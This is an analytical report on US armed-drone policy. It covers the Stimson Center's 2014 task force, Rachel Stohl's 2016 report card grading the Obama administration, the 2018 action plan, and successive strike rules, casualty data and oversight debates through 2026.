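# Rachel Stohl's Stimson report card and action plan on US drone policy

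## Strikes outside war zones and the 2014 task force

The United States has used armed drones, which are remotely piloted aircraft that carry weapons, since the early 2000s. It has used them both to support its troops in wars such as those in Afghanistan and Iraq and to kill suspected terrorists in countries where it had no troops openly fighting, chiefly Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In 2014 a task force of the Stimson Center, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, made eight recommendations on how the government should use, disclose and export armed drones. A February 2016 report card, *Grading Progress on U.S. Drone Policy*, graded the Obama administration on those recommendations. The Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018) built on the task force's work with new recommendations for the Trump administration and Congress.

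Rachel Stohl directed the task force project and the 2018 action plan, and Lawfare, a national security law site, credits her as the report card's primary author. She is now Senior Vice President of Research Programs at the Stimson Center.

### Why location mattered

The Stimson Center published the task force's findings in June 2014 as *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy*. The report estimated that US drone strikes killed about 2,000 to 4,000 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, and several hundred in Yemen. The range is wide because the government published no count. Three private organisations (the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the New America Foundation and the Long War Journal) compiled tallies from press reports and other sources. Their totals were fairly close, but they classified the dead by different rules. New America, for example, counted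 the dead as militants if two or more news reports called them that, even if other reports said only "people".

Drone strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya drew far less criticism than those in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The task force said this was because drones in the first three countries supported large, open fighting. The United States had tens of thousands of soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its manned aircraft flew openly over Libya while rebels fought the government on the ground. It was not openly fighting on a comparable scale in Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia. It was also unclear whether those countries' governments consented to the strikes. Pakistan's parliament and courts declared them unlawful, while some Pakistani officials kept cooperating with them.

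Drones made a campaign of strikes outside war zones practical. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whom the Stimson Center task force cited, estimated that there had been 465 targeted killings away from battlefields since November 2002, about 98 percent of them by drone. The task force doubted that the United States would have attempted nearly as many by other means. Manned aircraft would have put more civilians at risk, Americans would have died in ground raids, and host governments would have found it harder to deny knowing about either.

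### War, self-defence or policing

Washington gave two legal grounds for strikes outside war zones. The first was that the United States was at war. Congress had authorised force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013), released with a speech by President Obama on counterterrorism, identified the enemy as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "their associated forces". Under the law of armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters whatever they are doing at the time, and it does not have to give them a hearing first or compensate their families. The second ground was self-defence, which allows a state to use force abroad when necessary to prevent an imminent attack.

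Many legal experts and allied governments disagreed. Siemion (2017) explains in *Presidential Policy Guidance* that they held that law enforcement standards, which come from human rights law, apply outside recognised war zones. Those standards are much stricter, broadly allowing police to kill only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life.

The disagreement is over whether the laws of war apply to fighters wherever they go. If they do, an al-Qaeda member asleep in a Yemeni village is as lawful a target as a soldier asleep in barracks. If they apply only where violence reaches a certain intensity, the Red Cross's test for distinguishing armed conflict from riots or banditry, then the same man is a criminal suspect and the state must try to arrest him. A state can instead claim self-defence, but only if the threat is imminent, which lawyers traditionally took to mean that an attack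 was so close it left no time to deliberate. US officials applied the term to future attacks of unknown kinds by people they could not always name.

The dispute was still in the courts eleven years after the task force reported. Two Yemenis whose relatives died in a US strike in 2012 sued Germany, because signals for such missions pass through the American air base at Ramstein. A court in Münster held that Germany must ensure that the United States complies with international law when it uses the base, but a higher court in Leipzig disagreed (Rešlová, *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*). In July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court also found for the government (Jones 2025, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*), though according to DW it accepted that Germany has some duty to protect fundamental rights in such cases. The case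 was about Germany's obligations and only indirectly about those of the United States.

### Who told Congress

Both the CIA and the military carried out strikes outside war zones, but they answered to different congressional committees. A CIA strike was a "covert action", an operation in which the government intends to hide its role. The president had to authorise it in a written finding. The CIA could limit advance notice to the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, eight people in all. Afterwards the executive had to inform the full intelligence committees, but not the rest of Congress.

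The law bars the military from covert action but exempts "traditional military activities", which can also be secret. The military reported its strikes to the armed services committees. Because the CIA and the military planned most strikes together, the Stimson Center task force feared that an administration could choose which one formally commanded a strike based on whose oversight committees were likely to ask fewer questions.

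Attempts to close the gap had made little progress. In February 2014 Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, tried to hold a joint classified hearing with the intelligence committee, but the White House refused his committee's members the clearances they needed. A 2013 law required the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees after every targeted strike outside Afghanistan and to explain how it chose targets. By mid-2014 the Pentagon had not fully complied, and a draft of the next defence bill would have withheld a quarter of the responsible office's funds until the Pentagon did so.

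### The 2013 strike rules

Obama had already tightened the rules on 22 May 2013, when he signed the Presidential Policy Guidance, which governed strikes "outside areas of active hostilities". That phrase has no legal definition. Officials considered the scope and intensity of the fighting when deciding where the rules applied, and under Obama they exempted Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and, for a time, parts of Libya.

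The White House's public summary, *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force in Counterterrorism*, set out the conditions for strikes outside war zones. Officials needed a legal basis for the strike, and the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". Officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. They also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option remained.

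The full text stayed secret until August 2016, when a lawsuit was about to force its release. Under the process it described, the CIA or the Pentagon nominated a person once its own chief lawyer had cleared the target. The deputy heads of the national security agencies then reviewed the case and advised the heads. If the heads all agreed, they could approve the strike and notify the president. The president decided if they disagreed or if the target was American.

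On paper, these standards were much stricter than the law of armed conflict, which tolerates some civilian deaths if they are proportionate to the military gain. But they were policy, and the president could approve exceptions. "Non-combatant" also excluded anyone whom the United States considered part of an enemy force or a lawful target in self-defence, so the protection of civilians depended on the government's judgement of who was a civilian. The White House said that it would not treat every man of military age near a target as a combatant. The rules did not change everything at once. Woods (2013), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found signs in the White House's papers that the CIA would keep control of strikes in Pakistan until at least 2014. Signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour resembles that of militants, seemed likely to last as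 long.

### The task force

In the same speech that announced the rules, Obama promised to look at ways to extend oversight beyond Congress, including a special court or an independent board within the executive branch. Stimson set up its task force in response. The co-chairs were John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon adviser. The other eight were:

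- David Barno, a retired general who had commanded US and coalition forces in Afghanistan
- John Bellinger, former legal adviser at the State Department
- Lincoln Bloomfield, a former assistant secretary of state and chairman of Stimson's board
- Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot
- Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon planning official and Air Force pilot
- Peter Lichtenbaum, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department
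- Philip Mudd, formerly deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center
- Jeffrey Smith, former general counsel of the CIA

The task force's ten members met over a year. Three working groups, on defence and economics, ethics and law, and export controls and regulation, gave them background papers. The groups included people from Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross, and the military drone makers General Atomics and Lockheed Martin, but the ten members alone were responsible for the conclusions. All ten had worked in the executive branch, and they wrote that they had "great respect" for the officials who decided on strikes. That experience gave the report's criticisms unusual weight in Washington, but it is also a reason for some caution about the finding that those officials acted in good faith, which outsiders had little means of checking.

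To keep the report short, the task force set several subjects aside for a possible later one, including autonomous weapons (machines that select and attack targets with no human input), the killing of US citizens, the exact reach of the 2001 authorisation, privacy, and drones in domestic airspace. It still discussed autonomous weapons briefly, noting that Pentagon policy at the time forbade any drone to fire without human approval, though senior officials could allow it later. It also recommended that the government study the matter.

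### Lawful, perhaps, but not the rule of law

The task force took a position between those of the government and its critics. It called Washington's legal arguments "plausible" and rejected the charges that the strikes were illegal and that drones kill a disproportionate number of civilians. Drone operators can watch a target for days before firing, and the task force judged that drones killed few civilians compared with other weapons.

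That second judgement is hard to test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism put civilian deaths in Pakistan at 416 to 951. Civilians made up between a fifth and a quarter of the dead if the low figure is compared with the low estimate of all deaths there, and the high figure with the high estimate, though the estimates do not all come from one tally. Whether that share is large depends on what the alternative would have been, and there was little to compare drones with because they carried out nearly all such killings.

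The task force then disagreed with the government, arguing that a policy can be legal and still fall short of the rule of law. It used the US Army's definition, which requires laws to be public, equally enforced and independently adjudicated. A villager in Yemen could not find out whether renting a room to a militant, or sitting in a meeting with one, made him a target. If he thought he was on a target list by mistake, he had no court to go to. Other states could also copy the practice. If Russia killed its opponents in Ukraine with drones, called them terrorists and declined to show evidence for fear of exposing its sources, the United States would have trouble objecting.

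The members also had strategic doubts. Extremist groups had spread from the Afghan border region to countries as far apart as Mali and Syria while the strikes went on. They thought the strikes might be winning recruits for those groups and weakening respect for borders, and that their low cost might tempt Washington to fight indefinitely. As far as the members knew, nobody in the executive branch had systematically weighed these risks against the benefits.

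Human rights advocates welcomed much of this but disliked the legal reasoning. In *Stimson Center Releases Report on Drone Policy*, a post for Human Rights First, Rodriguez objected that the task force treated every terrorist threat as armed conflict. The task force had written that modern conflicts left the law of war "almost incoherent in practice". Rodriguez thought the law was usable enough, and that the government first had to establish whether it was in an armed conflict at all. The objection is fair, because much of the uncertainty the task force described arises only if one accepts that the war has no borders.

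### The eight recommendations

The Stimson Center task force asked the government to:

1. review the strategy behind counterterrorism strikes by drone, including their costs and benefits;
2. be more open about strikes;
3. move general responsibility for strikes from the CIA to the military;
4. strengthen oversight of strikes outside war zones, above all through an independent commission;
5. work with allies on international norms for lethal force outside traditional battlefields;
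6. assess where drone technology is heading, autonomous weapons included, and draw up a research and development strategy across agencies;
7. reform the rules on drone exports and the aviation rules that held back American manufacturers;
8. speed up work on admitting civilian drones safely to US airspace, which Congress had required by 30 September 2015.

The task force's first four recommendations deal directly with the strikes. The task force wanted the review to assess how past strikes had affected terrorist groups' capabilities, morale and recruiting, as well as opinion in the communities under attack and cooperation with allies. The review was also to compare strikes with other methods country by country and produce guidelines on when a strike is appropriate. The president was to set a deadline, report to the whole of Congress and publish an unclassified version. If the president did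 not do this, Congress should order the review itself.

The task force wanted the government to routinely acknowledge strikes promptly after they happened. At that point, Washington had acknowledged only four deaths, all of US citizens. Officials who wanted to keep a strike secret would have to justify doing so, the government would review each such decision at least once a year, and the United States would generally stop promising foreign governments to keep its strikes secret. The government would publish the approximate number and locations of strikes, the number of people killed and the groups they belonged to, the identities of the civilians killed, and how many strikes the CIA and the military had each carried out. A separate report would explain the legal basis for the strikes.

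The task force wanted to move strikes from the CIA to the military to avoid duplication and the risk that the two would judge intelligence by different standards. The military's targeting procedure was at least publicly known, and it included legal advice throughout and a review after each strike. Outsiders could not tell who checked the CIA's decisions. The CIA would still supply intelligence, and the task force allowed for rare exceptions to the transfer. Rodriguez supported the move but doubted that it alone would bring openness, because the military's special operations command could also work largely out of public view. The task force had said much the same about secret military strikes, so the third recommendation depended heavily on the second.

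The most ambitious proposal was an independent commission, which the president would create by executive order. Its members would be respected people from military, intelligence, diplomatic, legal and human rights backgrounds, appointed by the president for fixed terms and given full security clearances. It would have its own staff and budget, and it could inspect government documents and interview officials. It would examine the whole approval process at both agencies and study selected past strikes to determine whether each was lawful, whether it worked and which civilians it killed. It could recommend corrections and ways to compensate families. It would report annually to the president and to the armed services and intelligence committees together, so that both sets of committees would get the same account, which they had not been getting. The president could remove only intelligence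 sources and other legitimately privileged material from the report, and a public version would follow.

The commission would have had no say before a strike, and it could not have punished anyone or awarded compensation itself. A later president could have abolished it with another executive order.

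## The 2016 report card on the Obama administration

Stohl published the report card on 23 February 2016, twenty months after the task force reported and eleven months before Obama left office. She found that the administration had done little to carry out the task force's recommendations and gave it no grade higher than a C.

### How Stohl graded

Stohl graded the eight recommendations and, separately, four narrower demands within them. According to the Stimson Center's press release for the report card, *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy* (2016), an A meant that the government had implemented every element of a recommendation, an F meant no discernible progress, and a U, for "unknown", meant too little public information to judge.

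The analysis was Stimson's own. Task force members contributed to it, but the task force as a body did not endorse it. Two members, Rosa Brooks and Lincoln Bloomfield, spoke at the launch.

Stohl (2016) explained the grades in *Grading the Obama Administration's Progress on Drone Policy*. The table summarizes her reasons and those in the press release.

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review strategy, costs and benefits | U | No public sign of a review, and no way for outsiders to measure whether strikes worked |
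| 2. Be more open about strikes | D | Few documents released, mostly under court order |
| 2a. Acknowledge strikes abroad | C | Some progress, though officials remained reluctant |
| 2b. Publish numbers, places and deaths | F | Officials rarely gave figures, even as totals |
| 2c. Publish a report on the legal basis | F | No progress towards one |
| 3. Move strikes from the CIA to the military | D | Very few public steps; reports of a plan for a command shared by both |
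| 4. Strengthen oversight | F | Continued opposition to releasing information; no new mechanism |
| 4a. Create an independent commission | U | Unclear whether anyone had worked on it |
| 5. Develop international norms | D | Little beyond a promise in the 2015 export policy to work with other countries |
| 6. Assess technology and plan research | U | No public sign of an assessment or strategy |
| 7. Reform export and aviation rules | C | New export policy, but little information on how it worked; military and commercial drones still not distinguished |
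| 8. Speed up work on civilian drones in US airspace | C | A proposed rule for small drones and a registry, but slow progress |

Stohl illustrated the grades on openness with the strike that killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The government announced their deaths in 2015 but did not say exactly where the strike took place or whether a drone carried it out.

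In NPR's *Obama Administration Makes 'No Progress' On Drone Program Transparency*, an unnamed senior official responded that the White House went to "extraordinary lengths" to avoid civilian casualties. Stohl's complaint was that the public had no figures to check whether this was true.

### What the grades average

Stimson counted three C's, three D's, three F's and three U's. The averages below are not Stimson's and use the usual American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0.

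- The nine letter grades average 1.0, which is a D.
- All twelve items average 0.75 if each U counts as an F.
- The eight main recommendations average 1.17 if the two unknowns among them are left out.

The overall verdict is poor however the unknowns are treated. Even if every U were counted as an A, the twelve items would average 1.75, below a C.

The choice of items also affects the overall result. Four of the twelve concern openness about strikes, so failures there count several times. But two of the three C's are for exports and aviation, which have little to do with how the United States kills people. The recommendations on openness, the CIA's role, oversight and international norms average 0.75.

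### Inaction or secrecy

All these averages depend on the letter grades being correct, but a grader without access to classified information cannot tell whether the government has done nothing or has acted in secret. Stohl used only public information, leaving out what she had heard in off-the-record meetings, and acknowledged that the administration might have taken further steps that remained classified.

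The U grades solve only part of the problem, because the letter grades rest on the same public information. For example, the administration received a D for moving strikes to the military, but in June 2015 the White House had reportedly shown lawmakers a classified plan for a command structure shared by the CIA and the Pentagon. If officials had gone further than the press knew, that grade was too low.

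The objection fails against the two F's for withholding data and legal reasoning, because nothing done in secret could count as disclosure. It is also weak against two of the unknowns. The task force had asked for a public version of the strategic review and for a commission that would publish annual reports. The public had seen neither, so Stohl could have given lower grades for both. Only the U for technology and research seems unavoidable, because a classified strategy might have met much of that recommendation.

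The F for oversight is harder to judge. Six months after the report card, the government released the full text of its 2013 strike rules, which included a procedure for reports after each operation. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, the rules also required agencies to notify the "appropriate" members of Congress when they gained approval for a new plan, received wider authority to strike or carried out an operation. Outsiders had known little about these procedures. But the procedures dated from a year before the task force reported, so they were not progress on its recommendations, and they did not provide the independent review it wanted.

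### Whether the exercise was too gentle

The philosopher Laurie Calhoun, a critic of targeted killing, instead found Stimson too lenient. In *EPIC FAIL* (2016), she called the 2014 report "rather gentle on the drone warriors", and in the Libertarian Institute's *US Drone Policy Goes from Bad to Worse* (2018), she described the report card as a "gentle admonition".

Calhoun explained the gentleness partly by wrongly claiming that the government had commissioned the task force and selected its authors. The Stimson Center created the task force itself, as the Simons Center's *Stimson Center reports on U.S. drone policy* noted at the time. The members' careers and the drone makers' place on the working groups gave her better grounds for worrying about closeness to government and industry.

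The grades were harsh, and Calhoun did not dispute them. She objected mainly to the recommendations, which accepted that the United States could kill suspected terrorists by drone. A report card based on them could not test that assumption. An administration could have earned high marks by killing the same people more openly, under military command and with an independent commission reviewing the strikes afterwards. To Calhoun, who considers the killings assassinations, that would not be much of an improvement.

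### Six steps for Obama's last year

The report card also listed six things that the administration could still do before it left office:

1. release the 2013 strike rules;
2. conduct and publish a strategic review of drone strikes, including their costs and benefits;
3. explain the legal framework for strikes, and release the legal memos by the CIA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel;
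4. publish past data on strikes, including how many there were in each location, how many people died and who carried them out;
5. outline an international legal framework for drone use and a process for negotiating it;
6. propose changes to how the US Munitions List, which determines which exports fall under military controls, covers drones.

By January 2017 the administration had released the strike rules with redactions, published total numbers of strikes and deaths, and issued a long report on its legal reasoning. It had also joined other countries in issuing the declaration on drone exports and use, which was a start on the fifth item. It does not appear to have published a strategic review or changed the munitions list in the way Stohl wanted.

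### The release of the 2013 strike rules

The American Civil Liberties Union had sued in March 2015 to obtain the strike rules. The government withheld the entire document, citing a privilege that protects communications between presidents and their advisers. On 25 February 2016, two days after the report card was published, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ordered the government to let her read the document privately.

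McMahon (2016), in *Memorandum Order Directing Production of Documents for In Camera Review*, gave two main reasons. First, the privilege exists so that advisers can speak frankly, and a document can lose it by circulating among officials who merely carry out the president's policy. McMahon did not know who had received the rules. Second, she found it "difficult to fathom" what more the full document could contain than the White House's 2013 summary. If parts of the document closely matched the summary, the government might have given up its right to withhold those parts.

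On 4 March the government told the court that it would not fight to keep the rules secret and would prepare a redacted version, Courthouse News reported. It gave the ACLU the 18-page document on 5 August, along with four Pentagon documents, including one on which groups counted as "associated" with al-Qaeda. The ACLU welcomed the release but said it was still unclear where the rules applied and whether the president had waived them in particular cases. Stohl had asked for the full text in a *USA Today* column that the Stimson Center republished, so the redacted version only partly met her request.

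### The civilian casualty order

On 1 July 2016 Obama signed *Executive Order 13732* on civilian deaths. It addressed several of the task force's concerns, though it was not one of Stohl's six steps. Most of it applied to all US military operations, including those in declared war zones.

Agencies had to train their personnel to protect civilians, acquire better surveillance and more precise weapons, and take feasible precautions such as warning people before an attack. They were to review or investigate strikes that harmed civilians, considering credible information from outside groups. They were also to acknowledge US responsibility and offer condolences, which could include payments to the injured and the families of the dead.

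A separate section required the Director of National Intelligence to publish, by 1 May each year, the number of strikes outside war zones in the previous year and the estimated numbers of combatants and non-combatants killed. The report also had to describe the sources and methods behind the estimates and, where feasible, give general reasons why they differed from those of outside groups. National Security Council staff were to bring agencies together periodically to discuss trends in civilian casualties, but not individual incidents.

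Many of the order's duties applied only "as appropriate" and when consistent with the mission. Nobody could enforce them in court, so a bereaved family had no legal right to a payment, though it might receive one. A later president could also cancel any part of the order, and in 2019 a White House order revoked the requirement for an annual strike report.

### The first official totals

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the first official figures on the day Obama signed the order. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covered his presidency up to the end of 2015. ODNI published a second set in its *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) on 19 January 2017, Obama's last full day in office.

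| Period | Strikes | Combatants killed | Non-combatants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2009 to 31 December 2015 | 473 | 2,372–2,581 | 64–116 |
| 2016 | 53 | 431–441 | 1 |

Non-combatants made up about 2 to 5 percent of the dead in the first set of figures. Private organisations estimated many more non-combatant deaths for the same period, from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. ODNI said that the government had intelligence these groups lacked, that terrorists sometimes planted false reports in the local media, and that some people whom outsiders counted as civilians were combatants.

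ODNI listed some of the signs officials used to decide whether someone belonged to an armed group, including whether he performed functions like a soldier's, whether he gave or carried out orders, and whether his actions showed that he had really joined. Officials counted a person as a non-combatant if they had too little evidence to call him a combatant. This rule was more cautious than critics had feared, but outsiders still could not check how officials applied it to any particular death.

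The totals also left out much of what Stohl had requested. They gave no breakdown by country or agency, and the first set combined seven years. It was also unclear what counted as a strike. Zenko, in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, presumed that the figures covered attacks by manned and unmanned aircraft, while the Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016) also included special operations raids. The average strike killed about eight combatants in 2016, compared with about five in the earlier period, but the figures did not explain the increase.

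For 2016, ODNI said it had found no discrepancies between the government's assessments and "credible" outside reports of non-combatant deaths. The government decided which reports were credible, so this was weaker confirmation than it might seem.

### The legal report and the missing memos

On 5 December 2016 the White House published its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016), a 61-page account of the legal grounds on which the administration used force abroad. It covered US and international law, and policies on detention and interrogation. Hina Shamsi, director of the national security project at the ACLU (2016), called it "long overdue and welcome", though she also had criticisms. Ten months earlier the administration had received an F for not publicly explaining its legal grounds, and the report largely supplied that explanation.

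The report gave Stohl an official explanation of the law but not the underlying legal memos, which would have shown the advice agencies had relied on. The government kept fighting to withhold those memos. On 21 December an appeals court ruled that it could withhold 52 documents that the ACLU was seeking and seven others that a lower court had ordered it to disclose, according to Justia's *ACLU v. US DOJ* (2016).

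### The steps with no visible result

The strategic review would have mattered most for deciding whether to continue the strikes. ODNI said that agencies carefully reviewed every strike to assess its effectiveness, but it published none of those reviews. Reviews of individual strikes might also miss wider effects such as recruitment.

The Stimson Center's 2018 action plan listed the main documents behind US drone policy, including the strike rules, the casualty order, the joint declaration and the legal report. It listed no strategic review and no revision of the munitions list. The list was selective and might have omitted a minor technical change to export controls, but it would probably have included a published review of whether the strikes worked.

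### How much credit Stimson deserves

The administration took several of Stohl's steps within a year, though the report card may not have been the reason. The Stimson Center came close to crediting the report card in 2016, when the British magazine *Prospect* shortlisted the centre for a think tank award. The centre said that the "continued spotlight" from Stohl and the centre had "resulted in adoption of increased transparency measures".

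The ACLU's lawsuit explains the disclosure of the strike rules much better than Stohl's request, which probably made little difference. The suit began long before the report card, and the government gave up its claim to total secrecy only after McMahon ordered it to produce the document.

Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, announced on 7 March 2016, thirteen days after the report card, that the government would publish casualty figures. Officials had to agree on figures for seven years of strikes, so they seem unlikely to have gone from Stohl's criticism to a public commitment that quickly. The Associated Press (2016) reported that lawmakers had also long pressed for such figures. According to PBS, Monaco said that openness was the best way to keep the strikes legitimate and preserve allies' support.

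The courts did not force the government to publish the totals. In a separate ACLU case, an appeals court ruled in April 2016 that the CIA could keep its strike records secret. The judges knew that the administration had promised to release figures but declined to send the case back for that reason (*Am. Civil Liberties Union v. DOJ*, 2016). The government was winning the secrecy argument in court when it published the totals, so political pressure probably mattered more than legal pressure. The task force's 2014 report may have added to the political pressure by showing that former generals and intelligence officials also wanted more openness. There is much less reason to think that the 2016 grades changed the outcome.

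## The 2018 action plan on strike rules, disclosure and oversight

By the time the Stimson Center published its action plan in June 2018, the Trump administration had replaced Obama's strike rules, kept the new ones secret and increased the number of strikes. The plan gave no grades but made 14 recommendations to the administration and five to Congress, although the Stimson Center's web summary gives the total as 18. Thirteen of the 19 concern American strikes, and the other six concern drone exports and intelligence shared with foreign forces.

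### Who made the plan

The Stimson Center was the named author and took sole responsibility for the contents. Shannon Dick, a research associate, helped Stohl with research, analysis and drafting. A study group of 11 experts advised them for a year, each in a personal capacity.

Four of the 11 (John Bellinger, Missy Cummings, Peter Lichtenbaum and Jeffrey Smith) had served on the 2014 task force. This time there were no retired generals. The new members included Hina Shamsi of the ACLU, Andrea Prasow of Human Rights Watch, and Dan Mahanty of CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

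The study group was therefore closer to the critics of the strikes than the task force had been. The ACLU was suing to obtain the new strike rules at the time, and Open Society Foundations, which funded the report, had an adviser in the group. These ties matter little for the plan's requests to publish documents, but they are a reason to check its account of how far the administration had loosened its rules.

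Stohl met National Security Council staff on 25 October 2017. According to the ACLU's *PSP FOIA Document* (2021), the administration secretly adopted its new rules that month. The action plan still had to rely on press reports for the rules' contents.

### More strikes, counted differently

The plan took its figures from New America, which counted more than 550 strikes in Obama's eight years, or about 69 a year. Trump authorised at least 80 in his first year, about 16 percent more than that average. The increase was much sharper in Somalia, where the United States carried out 22 strikes in Trump's first year, compared with 21 from 2011 to 2016.

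The Stimson Center warned that the Pentagon might count more strikes than New America, which treats attacks close together in time and place as one strike. The Pentagon had begun to report several strikes at once, and outsiders could not verify them separately. The problem persisted, and New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* describes a press release that mentioned "airstrikes" without a number. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, later counted two.

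The pace of strikes in Somalia kept rising after the plan appeared. Just Security's *What Counts As Sufficient Transparency on Civilian Casualties in Somalia* cites *New York Times* figures of 63 strikes in 2019 and 32 in the first quarter of 2020.

### What the 2017 strike rules changed

Press reports described three changes. Officials no longer had to show that a target posed an imminent threat. They needed only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present, instead of the near certainty Obama had required. Commanders could also approve more strikes without sign-off from senior officials in Washington. The rules still required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt.

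The government released a redacted version of the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) on 30 April 2021, after the ACLU and the *New York Times* sued. The document moved the threat test from individuals to groups. The United States could strike a group if it had legal authority and the group was either fighting the United States or posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to it. A low-ranking member with no plans to attack Americans could therefore be a target.

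Agencies submitted proposals for anything from one operation to a long campaign. Counterterrorism officials and the deputy heads of the national security agencies reviewed them, and the president had to approve some, such as those for a first campaign against a new group. Each proposal also set out who could approve individual strikes.

Several agencies still reviewed campaigns, though they no longer reviewed each target. The Stimson Center therefore went slightly too far in suggesting that the administration had eliminated interagency review.

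The Stimson Center had been too generous about civilian protection. The rules allowed agencies to propose exceptions to any standard. Biden's officials later found that the rules for particular countries often required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men, according to a *New York Times* story that Gulf News reprinted. Drone crews are probably more likely to mistake men for fighters than other civilians, so the exception weakened protection for the people who most needed it.

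### Speed and review

Supporters of looser rules argue that Washington is too slow, since a target may be in the open for only minutes, and that a commander in the region may understand the situation better than a committee thousands of miles away. The 2017 rules described greater freedom for agencies as a response to the spread of al-Qaeda and Islamic State. National Security Council spokesman Brian Hughes made a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), saying the administration would not tolerate "Biden-era bureaucracy" that held back the military.

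The Stimson Center answered that a precise weapon is no help if the intelligence is wrong. It recommended that several agencies again examine the intelligence on each target before a strike, as they had under the 2013 strike rules. It did not explicitly ask the administration to restore the individual threat test or the stricter standard for confirming that the target was present.

The plan did not include figures on how many mistakes these reviews had prevented or how many targets had escaped because of them, so it is hard to judge how much the reviews slowed strikes. But rules can provide separately for urgent cases, as Biden's later rules did.

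Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office and required White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. He issued permanent rules in October 2022 in the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Under these rules, the president approved each named target after several agencies had reviewed it, and officials re-examined the list every year. An agency head could ask for a faster decision in an emergency.

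| | 2013 rules | 2017 rules | 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pose a threat | The person | The group | The person |
| Who approves a target | Agency heads if unanimous, otherwise the president | Officials or commanders named in an approved campaign plan | The president |
| Certainty that the target is present | Near certainty | Reasonable certainty, as reported | Near certainty, as reported |
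| Certainty that no civilians will be hurt | Near certainty | Near certainty, often lower for men | Near certainty |
| In force | 2013–2017 | 2017–2021, and again since January 2025 | 2022–2025 |

The 2022 rules met the Stimson Center's demand for review but left two large exceptions. The Protection of Civilians in Conflict Caucus (2022), a group of members of Congress, praised Biden for reportedly ending signature strikes. But the text of the rules, released the next year, still let the president approve strikes on people the government had not identified. The rules also did not cover self-defence, including the defence of foreign partners under attack. The ACLU objected that the administration had repeatedly justified strikes on those grounds.

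The White House told Congress that Trump had cancelled Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules. The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook* had warned in 2022 that a later administration could easily undo Biden's new standards because they were only presidential policy.

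### Publishing the rules and the numbers

The Stimson Center asked the administration to publish and explain any new rules. It also wanted the administration to make public two reports that Congress had recently required in a defence act, one on the legal and policy basis for using force (section 1264) and one on civilian casualties in military operations (section 1057). It asked that the annual report under Obama's civilian casualty order give the number and location of all drone strikes and of the people they killed.

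Obama's strike rules stayed secret for over three years, Trump's for about three and a half and Biden's for about nine months. The government released the first two sets only after lawsuits (ACLU, 2022). When it released Biden's in 2023 (Kokotakis, 2023), the ACLU complained that it should not take lawsuits to make such policies public.

The administration missed the 1 May 2018 deadline for the annual strike report, and in March 2019 the White House's *Revocation of Reporting Requirement* (2019) abolished the report. Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the Pentagon's casualty report was "more comprehensive in certain ways". It is more comprehensive in that it also covers war zones, but it leaves out CIA strikes, strike totals and combatant deaths, all of which the abolished report had covered. The rest of the casualty order remained in force.

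Biden did not bring the annual report back. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that Africa Command also stopped giving death tolls when it resumed strikes in Somalia in July 2021. The practice varied after that. *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) describes a January 2024 press release that reported six militants and no civilians killed. By August 2026, releases gave only the date, the group and the distance from the nearest town.

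Loucks, a former State Department counterterrorism adviser, sets out the case for secrecy. Detailed accounts can reveal intelligence sources and methods. If the government names a man it believes it has killed, his group can embarrass it by releasing a new recording of him. Some foreign governments may cooperate only if they can deny it. The Stimson Center accepted that a few strikes might have to remain secret and that published reviews should protect sources. It argued that secrecy should be the exception, because without information the public cannot judge the strikes or hold anyone responsible for mistakes.

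The case for secrecy is much weaker for totals than for details of individual strikes. Africa Command published 22 quarterly reports on civilian harm, and Loucks found no instance of anyone saying the reports had caused a security problem. The command stopped publishing them after the report for the second quarter of 2025. When New America asked for missing death tolls in April 2025, the command supplied them. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025) put the total at about 76 combatants killed in 14 strikes. If the command could give those figures to a think tank, it could have included them in its press releases.

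A partner government's wishes do not always explain why the US military withholds death tolls. After joint operations in May 2026, Nigeria announced that 175 Islamic State fighters had died, while Africa Command gave no figure. Nobody has verified Nigeria's count.

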